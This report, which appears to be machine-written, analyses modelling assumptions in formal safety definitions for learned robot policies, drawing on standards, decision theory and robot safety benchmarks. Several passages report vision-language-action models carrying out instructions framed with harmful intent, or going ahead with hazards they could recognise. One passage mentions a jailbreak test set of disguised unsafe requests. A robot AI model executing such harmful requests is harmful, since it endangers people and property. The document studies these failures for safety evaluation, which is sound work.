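# Defining safety for learned robot policies: which modelling assumptions are defensible

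## What a formal definition of safety has to specify

A robot policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. Engineers long wrote this rule by hand, in separate programs that located objects, planned a path and drove the motors. A learned policy instead comes from training, either on recordings of people operating robots or by trial and error, so nobody writes down what the robot should do in a given situation. Calling such a policy safe requires a specification, which is a formal statement that the policy must satisfy. It covers the outcomes that matter, the people they can affect and the conditions of use. Each part rests on modelling assumptions, so two people who make different assumptions can agree on every measurement of a robot and still disagree about whether it is safe.

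### From hand-written controllers to learned policies

An engineer who wants to know how fast a conventional robot arm moves near a person can find the line of the program that caps its speed, read it and test it. The newest learned policies have no such line. Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, and Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three parts common to them. A visual encoder converts the camera images into lists of numbers. A language model combines these with the instruction and, in some systems, with readings from the robot's joints. An action decoder then converts the result into motor commands, such as a velocity for the gripper. The whole is a conditional probability distribution,

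π(a | o, l),

which gives the probability of each action a when the robot has observed o so far and the instruction is l.

Most of these models learn by imitation. People steer robots through tasks, and training adjusts the network's parameters to make the people's actions as probable as possible. One key collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million such demonstrations from 22 types of robot. The training objective has no term for harm. The policy may carry hot drinks carefully if the demonstrators did, but if none of them carried one past a stranger, the demonstrations don't determine what the robot will do when it has to.

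A learned policy can still be controlled. A separate program can watch the arm's speed and cut the power above a cap, whatever network drives the arm. But somebody has to choose the cap, and many dangers have little to do with speed. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) note that roboticists have traditionally defined physical safety as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its surroundings. This definition suits collisions, falls and dropped objects, but it works poorly when a robot hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or shuts off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance. The arm grips and moves the same way whether it hands the blueberry to the infant or to the infant's mother, so the danger depends on who receives it. With the electricity, the danger depends on the time. Sinha and colleagues also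 concede that such dangers can't be cleanly separated from physical ones, because a mistake about meaning eventually has physical consequences.

### States, hazards and harms

A state is a full description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment: the angles of the joints, the temperature of the drink in the gripper, the position of everyone in the room. The robot has only observations of parts of it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an image can show an object's shape and still leave its mass and friction uncertain. An action is the command that the policy issues at one time step. The world responds, a new state follows, and the sequence from start to finish is a trajectory,

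τ = (s0, a0, s1, a1, …, sT).

When a robot delivers coffee, each delivery is one trajectory. People and spills are not fully predictable, so a policy running in given surroundings produces a probability distribution over trajectories. A formal definition of safety is a condition on that distribution.

Harm is an outcome bad enough for a person, or for what they value, that the specification must limit it. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The machine-safety standard ISO 12100 places a hazardous situation between the two, in which a person comes within the hazard's reach. For example, hot coffee is a hazard, a person within splashing distance of it is in a hazardous situation, and a scald is the harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) bases formal definitions for robots on this sequence from hazard to harm. Risk is the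 probability of harm combined with its severity.

Which link of the chain someone counts matters a good deal. *LEASH* (2026) tests a robot safeguard built from gates that each return a safety score. It uses a single label, HARM, for damage that has happened and for situations that would likely cause damage if nobody intervened. The label covers both an arm about to hit a person and an arm that has struck the table top. In some tasks, an attempt to grasp a hazardous object counts even if the robot stops later. The stated reason is consistency, because deciding how close each run came to actual damage would be subjective. That seems a fair trade-off for testing a safeguard, but this harm rate is not an injury rate. A jumpy policy that always stops in time would have a high harm rate and a low injury rate.

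A constraint is a requirement on states, actions or trajectories, and a violation is a failure to meet it. Constraints are imperfect proxies for harm. A robot may break a speed limit in an empty room without hurting anyone. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a robot is inside its permitted zone but moving too fast to stop at the edge, so meeting a constraint now does not guarantee meeting it a second later.

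### Freedom from unacceptable risk

The usual engineering definition of safety comes from Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who draft safety standards. The current edition, *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), which was confirmed in July 2025, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that society's current values accept in a given context. The first edition used "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. For artificial intelligence, *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) keeps the older wording but specifies harm "caused by the use of AI".

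"Safe" in this sense means that any remaining risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC call it a misunderstanding to read the word as "free of danger", and they advise drafters to drop the adjective where it adds nothing, writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Their procedure is to identify the likely users and anyone else the product affects, then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then the hazards for each stage and condition of use. The last step is to estimate the risk to each group and, if it is not tolerable, reduce it until it is.

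The second step is difficult for a general-purpose robot. Unlike a kettle, a robot that does what people tell it has no intended use that can be written down in a sentence. Habli uses the term "under-specificity" for the gap between what people want from an AI system and the concrete specifications that engineers work from. Habli argues that the emphasis on generality widens this gap, because developers often avoid fixing a purpose at all. Without a fixed purpose, nobody can say how likely a harmful output is.

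The definition also deliberately leaves open how much risk is tolerable. Under a note to the corresponding entry for electrical energy storage in the IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia's *safety* (2023), users define intolerable risk "case by case". Habli frames the question as "acceptable risk to whom and given what else" and wants the affected people or their trusted representatives to help answer it, but offers no rule for when they disagree. The guide also doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard technical meaning of risk in many disciplines today is the expected value obtained by multiplying them. This makes one death equivalent to a large enough number of bruises, which may or may not be appropriate for a given specification.

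### Risk and what nobody knows

A second definition comes from decision theory. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, takes it over from the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson and builds it in steps. A system yields an outcome, and society attaches a cost to it. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold; anything below is a matter of quality. Risk is the expected cost of harm,

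R = Σ p(x) · c(x),

where x runs over the harmful outcomes, p(x) is the probability of each and c(x) its cost. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about p itself, of a sort that more information could in principle remove. Safety is then the reduction or minimisation of both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events.

Suppose that two coffee-carrying robots each scald ten people in 10,000 deliveries, by the best available estimate. One estimate is based on 10,000 deliveries in ordinary homes, the other on a simulation of an office. The estimated risks are equal, but their uncertainties differ greatly. The wording of Guide 51 doesn't cover that difference separately. Habli's account does, because it includes how much confidence the evidence supports.

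Whether a definition of safety needs a separate term for uncertainty is disputed. Some decision theorists hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty, which would make the term redundant. The argument for including it comes from engineering practice. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sort 24 principles from the literature into four categories, including safety reserves and procedural safeguards, and find that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps to explain important features of these methods. The essay *Safe Design* uses the example of the Titanic, whose watertight compartments were no excuse for carrying fewer lifeboats. The extra lifeboats are justified because the estimate of the hull's safety may be wrong, though they may look like poor value to someone who trusts that estimate.

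In principle, the probability should also include the chance of error. But *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* observes that probabilities seem to be known with certainty only in idealised cases such as fair dice, and Varshney gives several reasons why learned policies are far from such cases. The training examples may come from different circumstances than the cases met in use. They may also leave whole regions empty, where the system's behaviour depends on the learning method's built-in tendencies. And because a system meets only a finite number of cases in use, the harm it does can exceed the expected harm. For robots and similar machines, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that there are so many possible outcomes that it is nearly impossible to list them, let alone ask people how bad each would be for them.

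This definition also has gaps. It calls for reducing two quantities but doesn't specify how to trade one off against the other, so it cannot rank a well-understood policy against one whose estimated risk is lower but less certain. It also sets no level at which reduction can stop, so it can show that one policy is safer than another but not that a policy is safe enough. Its threshold excludes small harms, however often they occur. The engineering definition does include a stopping level, but someone has to set it. A working specification needs elements of both definitions.

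### Six choices

Between them the two definitions leave six things for the writer of a specification to settle.

1. Outcomes: which events count as harms, and how bad each one is. Injury thresholds such as limits on contact force do this for collisions. Broken property, fright and an hour's delay need answers of their own.
2. Baseline: the course of events with which one compares the robot's conduct when deciding whether it did harm. Under a counterfactual notion of harm, a person whom the robot bruises has suffered harm only so far as they would have been better off under the baseline.
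3. Parties: whose harm counts, and how to add it up. An affected party is anyone whose harm the specification counts. The user asked for the robot's help and a bystander did not, which may or may not matter. Varshney shows with a loan decision how much can depend on this: the applicant wants approval, the lender wants it only for people likely to repay, and society wants fairness between groups, so each would write a different cost function.
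4. World model: how the surroundings respond to the robot, how people move, and the operating conditions, meaning the places, people, tasks and disturbances for which the specification claims to hold.
5. Preference model: what people want and how well the robot can know it. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen also expects it, without saying so, not to mix bleach with ammonia.
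6. Limit: how much risk the specification allows per stated unit of use, and whether the limit applies to an average or to every single trajectory. Constrained optimisation, which seeks the best task performance subject to a cap on expected harm, is one form. Societies set very different limits for different activities; Varshney and Alemzadeh contrast road traffic with commercial aviation, where people tolerate far fewer deaths.

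In schematic form, a policy π satisfies the specification if

ρ[ h(i, τ, b, u) ] ≤ δ(i) for every party i, every world model w in W and every u in U.

Here h is the harm to party i along trajectory τ, judged against baseline b and by preferences u. Running π in world w produces τ. The function ρ reduces a distribution of harms to one number, such as the expected value or the worst case, and δ(i) is the limit for party i. W and U are the sets of worlds and preferences that the writer considers possible. Other forms exist, such as one with a single limit on the total across all parties, but each has to specify the same elements.

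A definition of safety can depend on choices it does not state. The traditional rule that a robot must never enter an unsafe set of states is an example. If the unsafe set is collisions, then collisions are the only harms that count, and they count equally whoever is involved. The rule has no baseline, so a collision counts even if it kept the person from falling down the stairs. It also depends on a model of how the robot and the people around it move, leaves out preferences, and allows no collisions at all. These choices are sensible for a robot arm behind a fence, but each is open to argument for a robot in a living room.

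### A robot carrying coffee

For example, an elderly user who is unsteady on her feet wants a cup of hot coffee from the kitchen, and a visitor is standing between the kitchen and her chair. The robot can stand still, in which case the user fetches the coffee herself. It can bring the coffee by the direct route, which passes close to the visitor. Or it can take a slower detour around the visitor, in which case the user sometimes loses patience and gets up to meet it. The table gives the number of scalds per 10,000 deliveries, counting a cup that the user fetches herself as a delivery. All the numbers are invented, and all the scalds are equally severe.

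| Policy | Scalds to the user | Scalds to the visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stands still, user fetches the coffee | 40 | 4 |
| Direct route | 8 | 12 |
| Detour | 20 | 4 |

The visitor's 4 scalds in the first row happen when the user herself carries the cup past. ISO/IEC Guide 51 puts inherently safe design ahead of every other measure, so an engineer following it would first try to remove the hazard by using cooler coffee or a cup that cannot spill. The example keeps the cup and the coffee the same so that only the policy varies.

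Even this simple table reflects several of the six choices. Scalds are the only outcome it includes, so there is no penalty for a detour that lets the coffee go cold. It covers harm to the user and the visitor, but not to a cat underfoot. Each cell holds one exact figure, as if the probabilities were known exactly, and the figures apply to this room, this user and this visitor. The table does not specify the baseline, how to weigh the visitor's scalds against the user's, what either of them would prefer, or how many scalds are too many.

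### Five tests of an assumption

Some ways of making these choices are easier to defend than others. The following five tests for judging them are this report's own proposal, though most have precedents in the literature.

1. Someone can check the assumption while the robot is in operation. A timestamp reveals an outdated position estimate and a force sensor reveals an overload, but Gao and colleagues note that neither can verify that the robot has understood its task. A check made once before release also expires. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that a change of camera, firmware, room layout or policy can invalidate the evidence about a hazard, and bases the decision to release a robot on the complete configuration.

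2. If the assumption is wrong, the error is bounded or falls on the cautious side. Engineers get this effect from safety margins. Varshney and Alemzadeh give a counterpart for learned systems: let θ stand for the unknown circumstances, R(π, θ) for the policy's risk under them and R*(θ) for the lowest risk that anyone who knew θ could achieve, then choose the policy for which the largest value of R(π, θ) − R*(θ) is smallest. This limits the price of being wrong about θ, provided that the true circumstances are among those considered.

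3. A useful policy can satisfy a specification that rests on the assumption. Suppose that the visitor may lunge at the cup from any distance and at any moment. That errs on the cautious side, and no robot could then carry coffee through an occupied room. This test and the one before it often pull in opposite directions.

4. A useless or harmful policy cannot satisfy it. A robot that never moves meets every limit on speed and contact force, so those limits alone would certify an expensive coat stand. A policy can also meet a limit on one danger by creating another, and ISO/IEC warn drafters against measures that reduce one risk at the price of a second that is intolerable.

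5. Someone can justify the assumption to the people who bear the risk. An engineer may find it convenient to count only the user's scalds, since the user is the customer, but would have to explain that to the visitor. Habli asks for this kind of justification when he insists that the acceptability of a risk is a social question and that an open discussion should cover how benefits and risks fall on different people. Of the five tests it is the one that no measurement can decide, and an assumption can pass the other four and still fail it.

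## Which outcomes count as harm

A specification can limit only the outcomes its writer lists. The shortest list in use includes only injury from contact with the robot. Longer lists add injuries with other causes, such as fire, then damage to property, then fear and loss of trust, and finally breaches of social norms. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is about midway between these extremes, defining harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

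In the coffee example, every scald comes from the cup, and the robot touches nobody. If only injuries from contact with the robot count as harm, the three policies are equally safe, even though standing still leads to 44 scalds in total and the direct route leads to 20.

### Contact with the robot

Engineers can measure contact injury better than any of the other outcomes. In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people, and the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 took over its contact limits. The specification divides the body into regions and gives each a maximum force and a maximum pressure. It needs both, because a padded elbow and a screwdriver can push equally hard and do very different damage. These are three of the limits for contact that presses on or clamps the body:

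| Place on the body | Force | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Face (chewing muscle) | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 N | 120 N/cm² |
| Thigh (muscle) | 220 N | 250 N/cm² |

A force of 65 N is about the weight of a 6.6 kg object. The specification allows twice these values on the chest and thigh, but not on the face, for a brief blow that leaves the body part free to recoil.

The specification's pressure limits come from a single study at the University of Mainz. The researchers pressed a small metal surface against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The limit for each place is the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so about three quarters of the subjects had begun to feel pain at or below the limit. Pain is still a fairly cautious criterion because it usually starts well before an injury. Researchers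 can also test it on volunteers. The force limits come from a literature review and are meant to correspond to the smallest impact that could cause a minor injury such as a bruise.

A hundred healthy adults are a reasonable stand-in for factory workers, but not for children, frail old people, or anyone with brittle bones or thin skin. The user in the coffee example, who is elderly and unsteady on her feet, falls outside the group. For her, the onset of pain may be the wrong quantity to measure, because a push on the chest far below 140 N could knock her over.

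A specification needs to limit contact, or it permits a robot to shove people aside to finish its task. It also needs to cover other harms, because a robot that obeys contact limits could still burn down the house.

### Injury by another route

More than half of preventable deaths in the United States typically happen at home. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) lists the leading causes as falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. A robot can contribute to most of these without touching anyone, for example by leaving water on the floor or a pill bottle open.

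Because force sensors don't help here, someone has to track the temperature of the oil or the distance between the glass and the edge of the table, and predict what will follow. They also have to decide how long after the robot acts to keep counting harm. Suppose a robot lights a burner under a full pot of oil and leaves the kitchen. A trajectory that ends when the robot turns away from the stove contains no harm, but one that ends an hour later may include a fire caused by the same policy.

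The longer the period, the more the outcome depends on what other people do. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, study an extreme case of this, in which the harm lies only in the reason for the request. They take five simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl, and attach harmful reasons to them, such as making a dog sick. There are 51 reasons, each in three wordings that range from implied to blunt, and each has a harmless control of similar length. The task and the objects stay the same throughout. The vision-language-action model π0.5 completed 97.1% of the control runs and between 95.4% and 96.6% of the harmful ones. Three text filters that screen instructions flagged at most 6% of the implied requests, although human annotators recognised the intent in 82% of them. (The annotators also saw harm in 10% of the harmless controls.)

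These runs contain no harm if harm is defined as an outcome. The cheese ends up in the bowl, just as in the control runs, and the dog gets sick only if someone later feeds it the cheese. The label "harmful" applies to the instruction. A specification can still cover such cases, but its writer then has to consider what people will probably do with the result, which requires a model of those people.

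The study also shows that incompetence can easily be mistaken for safety. A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of the 560 runs in which the instruction included a reason, whether harmful or harmless, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence.

### Damage to things

Most robot simulators don't model breakage, so a policy can smash its way to a perfect score. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, address this by giving every object in a simulated home, and the robot itself, a health value that starts at 100 and falls towards 0 as damage accumulates. For mechanical damage, the loss at time t is

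d(t) = Λ · max(ε(t) − E, 0).

Here ε(t) is the load on a part of the object, and the program computes this load from the contact forces. E is the load that the part can bear without damage, and Λ sets how fast damage accumulates when the load exceeds E. An egg has a low E and a high Λ. Similar formulas cover damage from heat and liquids, and an object's health is that of its least healthy part.

Balaji and colleagues ran GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, on tasks from their set of 32. It opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs, but without damage in only 8%. GR00T would pass a safety specification that omits property damage.

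Another row of the same results shows why it matters which runs are counted. GR00T succeeded in moving an object from the counter to the microwave in 20% of runs and did no damage in those runs, but the average health across all runs was 29. If the successful runs stayed at 100, the failed ones must have averaged about 12. A "safe completion rate" records these runs only as failures, so it leaves out nearly all the damage.

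Someone has to set E and Λ by hand for each part of each object, and Balaji and colleagues describe their damage models as approximations. The health values still seem useful. They trained one policy on demonstrations that excluded every episode where an object's health fell below 95, and another on demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing the health values. In 20 trials each on a real arm, the first policy behaved unsafely 15% of the time and the second 75%. However, the health values don't extend to people, so a specification built on them alone would protect objects better than people.

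### A threshold or a scale

The contact limits are yes/no thresholds. A steady force of 64 N on the face passes, while 66 N and 600 N both fail. An engineer can check compliance with a force gauge, and nobody has to decide how many bruises equal a fracture. But a policy trained on this signal gets no extra reward for exceeding the limit by a smaller amount, and a bruised cheek and a broken jaw each count as one violation.

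Medicine and crash testing use graded scales instead. The Abbreviated Injury Scale runs from 1 for minor injuries to 6 for those that are usually fatal. For robots, Jindal and colleagues use four levels: none, minor, moderate and severe. In one of their scenarios, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. The model has to name the likely injury, grade its severity, and then grade it again after a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother. Five people answered the same questions for each scenario, and the researchers dropped scenarios on which the five disagreed too much. Leading models of September 2025 could tell whether a risk was highly severe in 88.7% of cases on average, but the top score for grading the severity that remained after an action was 66%. Grading is probably harder in practice, where ambiguous cases can't be dropped.

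A rule that doesn't grade harms by severity can also forbid too much. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) consider a surgical robot that strictly obeys Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids robots from injuring humans. The robot may refuse to perform a life-saving operation because an incision is an injury. The researchers' program for finding and repairing such gaps amended the law to require minimising harm, which makes sense only if some harms are worse than others.

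Comparing the sizes of different harms requires a common unit. In OopsieVerse, a smashed wine glass and a ruined laptop each lose 100 health points, because health measures how much of the object is gone, not what the loss means to its owner. When Balaji and colleagues use damage to train a policy by trial and error, they subtract w times the damage from the task reward. Someone has to choose the weight w, which determines how much task reward each point of damage cancels.

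The formula for mechanical damage combines the two approaches. It counts no damage for loads below E, and above E the damage grows with the load. Varshney's definition of harm has the same structure, with a threshold and costs. This structure seems the better default for injuries too, because it excludes trivial contact and still distinguishes between degrees of serious contact.

### What a collision constraint leaves out

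*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides robot safety into three parts. Action safety means keeping the robot's movements within physical constraints, such as limits on its joints, on contact force and on collisions. Decision safety means behaving appropriately for the objects and situation at hand. A robot can meet every physical constraint and still set a soft toy on a hot stove, hand someone a knife at the wrong moment or pour coffee too fast. Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over a long period of living or working with it.

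The coffee example is debatable, because a cap on how fast the pot tilts is as simple as any speed limit once someone has thought of it. The difficulty is thinking of it, and Sermanet and colleagues observe that common-sense constraints like this are hard to list exhaustively.

The division is more useful for finding the causes of harm than for deciding what counts as harm, because it sorts failures by where they arise, and one outcome can arise in several places. The visitor might get scalded because the arm jerked, because the robot chose to hand her a cup filled to the brim, or because she didn't expect the robot to turn and stepped into its path. Kim and colleagues would put the same burn under a different heading in each case.

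Collision tests miss harm that depends on what the objects in a scene are. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures this with pairs of scenes that require nearly the same movements but contain objects with different meanings. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into a harmless slot in the first scene and into a power socket in the second. The 51 tasks cover seven kinds of hazard, derived partly from ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity.

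Four models trained only on safe demonstrations completed more of the hazardous tasks as they improved at the safe ones. On a real arm, the model π0 completed 46.0% of safe instructions and 39.6% of unsafe ones, with 100 trials per condition. For tasks that involved handing something to a baby (a soft mannequin), the figures were 89% and 82%. A robot can complete these unsafe tasks without a collision. Because the safe and unsafe versions of each task demand similar skills, the comparison also largely rules out clumsiness as the only reason a robot avoided a hazard.

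Chen and colleagues record three stages of each run: whether the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object, whether the robot reaches a point just short of the irreversible step, and whether it completes the hazard. In simulation, π0 completed the hazard in 33% of unsafe runs but reached the point just before it in 61%. Many of the runs that reached that point without completing the hazard probably failed because the gripper slipped. A specification that counts only completed harm would count those runs as safe.

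Like any yes/no count, the averages ignore how severe each harm is. The 39.6% average gives equal weight to throwing away valuables, which happened in 41% of trials, and to handing a baby something dangerous. A robot that threw away valuables less often but handed babies dangerous objects more often could show a better average.

### Fear, trust and manners

A kitchen robot could repeatedly swing a knife five centimetres from someone's face without injuring anyone or damaging anything. A specification that doesn't count fear as harm would permit this. Counting fear requires measuring how people feel, either by asking them or by watching whether they step back, switch the robot off or stop coming into the kitchen. Kim and colleagues describe perceived safety as subjective, dependent on context and different for each person, and conclude that it is difficult to encode as a fixed constraint.

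Trust is also awkward because more of it isn't always better. A user who trusts the robot too little may grab the cup from it, and one who trusts it too much may walk into its path. The writer of a specification would want to limit the gap between how reliable people think the robot is and how reliable it actually is. That requires measuring both, and the robot's actual reliability is what the rest of the specification is meant to establish.

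Breaches of norms are the widest category of harm. If a definition of safety leaves them out, a robot can show a user's medical letters to a visitor and still count as safe. HazardArena covers this case as a privacy hazard, but norms also include politeness, tidiness and not interrupting, and the only available measure of a breach is people's opinion.

Sermanet and colleagues build their benchmark, ASIMOV, on opinion of this kind. Part of it starts from photographs of real homes and offices. An AI model proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and a second model edits the picture. The first model then writes situations and instructions for the edited picture. Another part draws on reports from about 100 American hospitals with emergency departments. The benchmark has about 2.9 million instructions in total, of which 1,140 have human labels. The model under test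 must classify whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with people. The best score, 84.3%, came from a model given written rules that the researchers' program had generated.

The researchers chose desirability because it is broader than the risk of injury, and they acknowledge that it varies with context and person. For example, grabbing a chainsaw is fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler. This breadth makes the score hard to interpret, because a disagreement about manners lowers it as much as one about the risk of burns.

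These tests also involve no physical movement. They measure whether a model recognises danger, but a model that does may still act dangerously. In HazardArena, a separate vision-language model used as a judge identified every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, while the robot policies, built on similar models, went ahead with hazardous actions of those types. Chen and colleagues suspect that training a model to act can suppress its safety knowledge or fail to put it to use.

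The same caution applies to ASIMOV's successors. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* describes ASIMOV-Agentic as a test of whether a system detects that a command will lead to a harmful outcome. In November 2026 Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, several hundred commands that disguise unsafe requests. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports a resistance of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, the model that supervises the robot's decisions, compared with 82% for an earlier model. These are the company's own figures, and nobody outside it has verified them. They measure the supervisor's resistance to disguised requests, which is useful but isn't a rate of harm.

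### When any movement counts as harm

*RoboShackles* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 1,200 hazardous scenes. Ten of the models produced an unsafe action every time, and the lowest rate among the other three was 95.67%.

Each scene is the first frame of a real robot recording, with a hazard edited in by an AI model. A knife might replace the mug that the robot was about to pick up, or a human hand might appear where it was going to put the mug down. Other scenes involve fire, electricity, overflowing water or objects near an edge. The test gives the model being tested this single image and an instruction, blanks out any other camera views it expects, and records the movements it predicts without carrying them out on a robot or in a simulator. The prediction counts as safe only if the first six numbers at every predicted step stay below 0.01 in size.

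All 1,200 scenes are hazardous, so a model that always moves scores 100% and one that never moves scores a perfect 0%. The test can't distinguish a policy that ignores danger from one that always moves, and these models more or less always move. Karne and Balaji point out that the models they study output only actions and have no way to refuse. A set of matching harmless scenes, like the twins in HazardArena, would have shown whether the hazard affected what the models did.

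The criterion also disregards where the movement goes. Pulling the knife away from the hand counts as unsafe, and so does pushing a glass back from the edge of the table. Yin and colleagues plan to collect demonstrations of robots resolving hazards, and their present criterion would mark every one of them as a failure. (Whether standing by can itself be harm depends on the baseline.)

The 0.01 threshold also has no fixed physical meaning. The models output between 7 and 26 numbers per step, depending on the robot. Chen and colleagues trained their policies to output the gripper's target position instead of a displacement, and in that format even a command to stay put can contain numbers well above 0.01. If any of the thirteen models works this way, the test counts holding still as unsafe. The researchers who ran the test also tried thresholds from 0.1 down to 0.0001, but this doesn't resolve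 the problem of units.

An arm that stays still can't hit anyone. If the numbers represent movement, the unsafe rate is therefore an upper bound on how often the arm could do harm by moving during those first steps. An upper bound of 100% carries no information. The result does show that these models have no built-in refusal that keeps the arm still when a hazard is in view, but it doesn't measure how often the arm injures someone, or even how often it moves dangerously.

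The second result is more informative. Yin and colleagues trained one of the models, WoG, on 6,000 hazardous clips with "no movement" as the correct answer and 6,000 ordinary demonstrations. Its unsafe rate fell from 98.92% to 9.67%, so a model can learn to freeze in most scenes of this type. However, the hazardous images in training came from an image editor and the safe ones from a camera, so the model may partly have learned to spot edited pictures. The effect on ordinary performance is also uncertain. On one set of standard tasks, the success rate fell from 73.7% to 64.1%. On another, it fell from 46.9% to 43.8% according to the paper's main text, but rose to 49.0% according to the supplement.

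### How wide the list should be

One objection to long lists is that they equate safety with good behaviour. Sermanet and colleagues generated a 306-line set of rules for robots that covers recycling and caring for plants as well as swinging the arm at high speed near people. If breaking any of these rules counted as unsafe, a robot could improve its safety record by recycling correctly. People normally use "safe" to refer to avoiding outcomes that good performance elsewhere can't make up for, and a list of everything undesirable doesn't separate those outcomes from the rest.

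Short lists of harms can pass robots that are obviously dangerous, as their critics usually point out. A robot can respect every contact limit in ISO/TS 15066 while handing a knife to a baby or dropping a phone on a lit stove. But the baby's injury is an ordinary cut. A list will count it if it includes every injury, however it comes about, whether or not it also includes manners. The same goes for five of HazardArena's seven kinds of hazard, which are dangerous mainly because they can end in poisoning, burns, cuts or electric shocks. Only property and privacy need entries of their own.

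So the strongest examples against a narrow list of harms support following the causal chain further, but they don't settle whether fear and norm violations belong on the list. Severity seems a better guide to that than the type of outcome. A startle is trivial, but an old woman who no longer dares to enter her own kitchen has suffered something more serious than a bruise, and so may someone whose diagnosis the robot has revealed to a neighbour. Ordinary rudeness can stay in the task objective, where the designer can trade it against speed and cost.

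Each harm added to the list also needs a person or system that can detect it while the robot is running. In HazardArena, the judge that detected every electrical hazard detected none of the property hazards, so a limit on property damage that relied on this judge would go unenforced.

Then there is the matter of combining the entries. Suppose that the coffee robot also startles the visitor 300 times per 10,000 deliveries on the direct route, 30 times on the detour and never when it stands still. These numbers are as invented as the others. Adding the user's scalds to the visitor's, which is itself a choice, gives the following:

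| Policy | Scalds | Startles |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stands still | 44 | 0 |
| Direct route | 20 | 300 |
| Detour | 24 | 30 |

If one startle counts as much as w scalds, the total harm is 44 for standing still, 20 + 300w for the direct route and 24 + 30w for the detour. The direct route is safest when w is below about 1/68, the detour is safest between there and 2/3, and standing still is safest above 2/3. Hardly anyone would say that a startle is two thirds as bad as a scald, but reasonable people could disagree about whether it is more or less than 1/68 as bad. Separate limits avoid this question. A writer who allows at most 100 startles per 10,000 deliveries and then asks for the fewest scalds gets the detour without converting one harm into the other, but has to defend the number 100.

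## What harm is measured against

A specification has to define which scalds count as harm done by the robot, and the simplest rules fail. If it counts only scalds that the robot physically causes, by spilling a cup that it is holding, then a robot that stands still does no harm, even though the user scalds herself 40 times per 10,000 deliveries and the visitor 4 times. If it counts every scald in the room, the total includes accidents that no policy could have prevented, and the same robot looks more dangerous in an unsteady person's home than in a steady person's.

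Neither rule accounts for what would have happened if the robot had behaved differently. Doing so requires a baseline. Two formal definitions of harm use different kinds of baseline, and they give different counts of how many people the same action harms.

### Shortfall against a default action

Under the most widely accepted philosophical definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They first choose a default action ā, such as giving a patient a placebo. If someone then takes action a in circumstances x, with outcome y, the harm is

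h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

Here U measures how well off the person is. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default could have produced, and P is the probability that it would have produced y* on this occasion, given what actually happened. Suppose the visitor turned abruptly and knocked the cup. The comparison keeps the abrupt turn and changes only what the robot did. If, under the default, she would have knocked the cup out of the user's hand in the same way, the robot did her no harm.

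The maximum with 0 discards the occasions on which the default would have been worse, so a scald that the robot prevents on Monday doesn't cancel one that it causes on Tuesday. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action in advance. Reversing the subtraction gives the expected benefit b, and the two are related by

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b] − E[h].

It follows that a robot which maximises expected well-being will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues change this exchange rate by having the robot maximise the harm-penalised utility

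V = U − λh,

where λ is the harm aversion. With λ = 2, the robot needs three units of benefit to justify one unit of harm.

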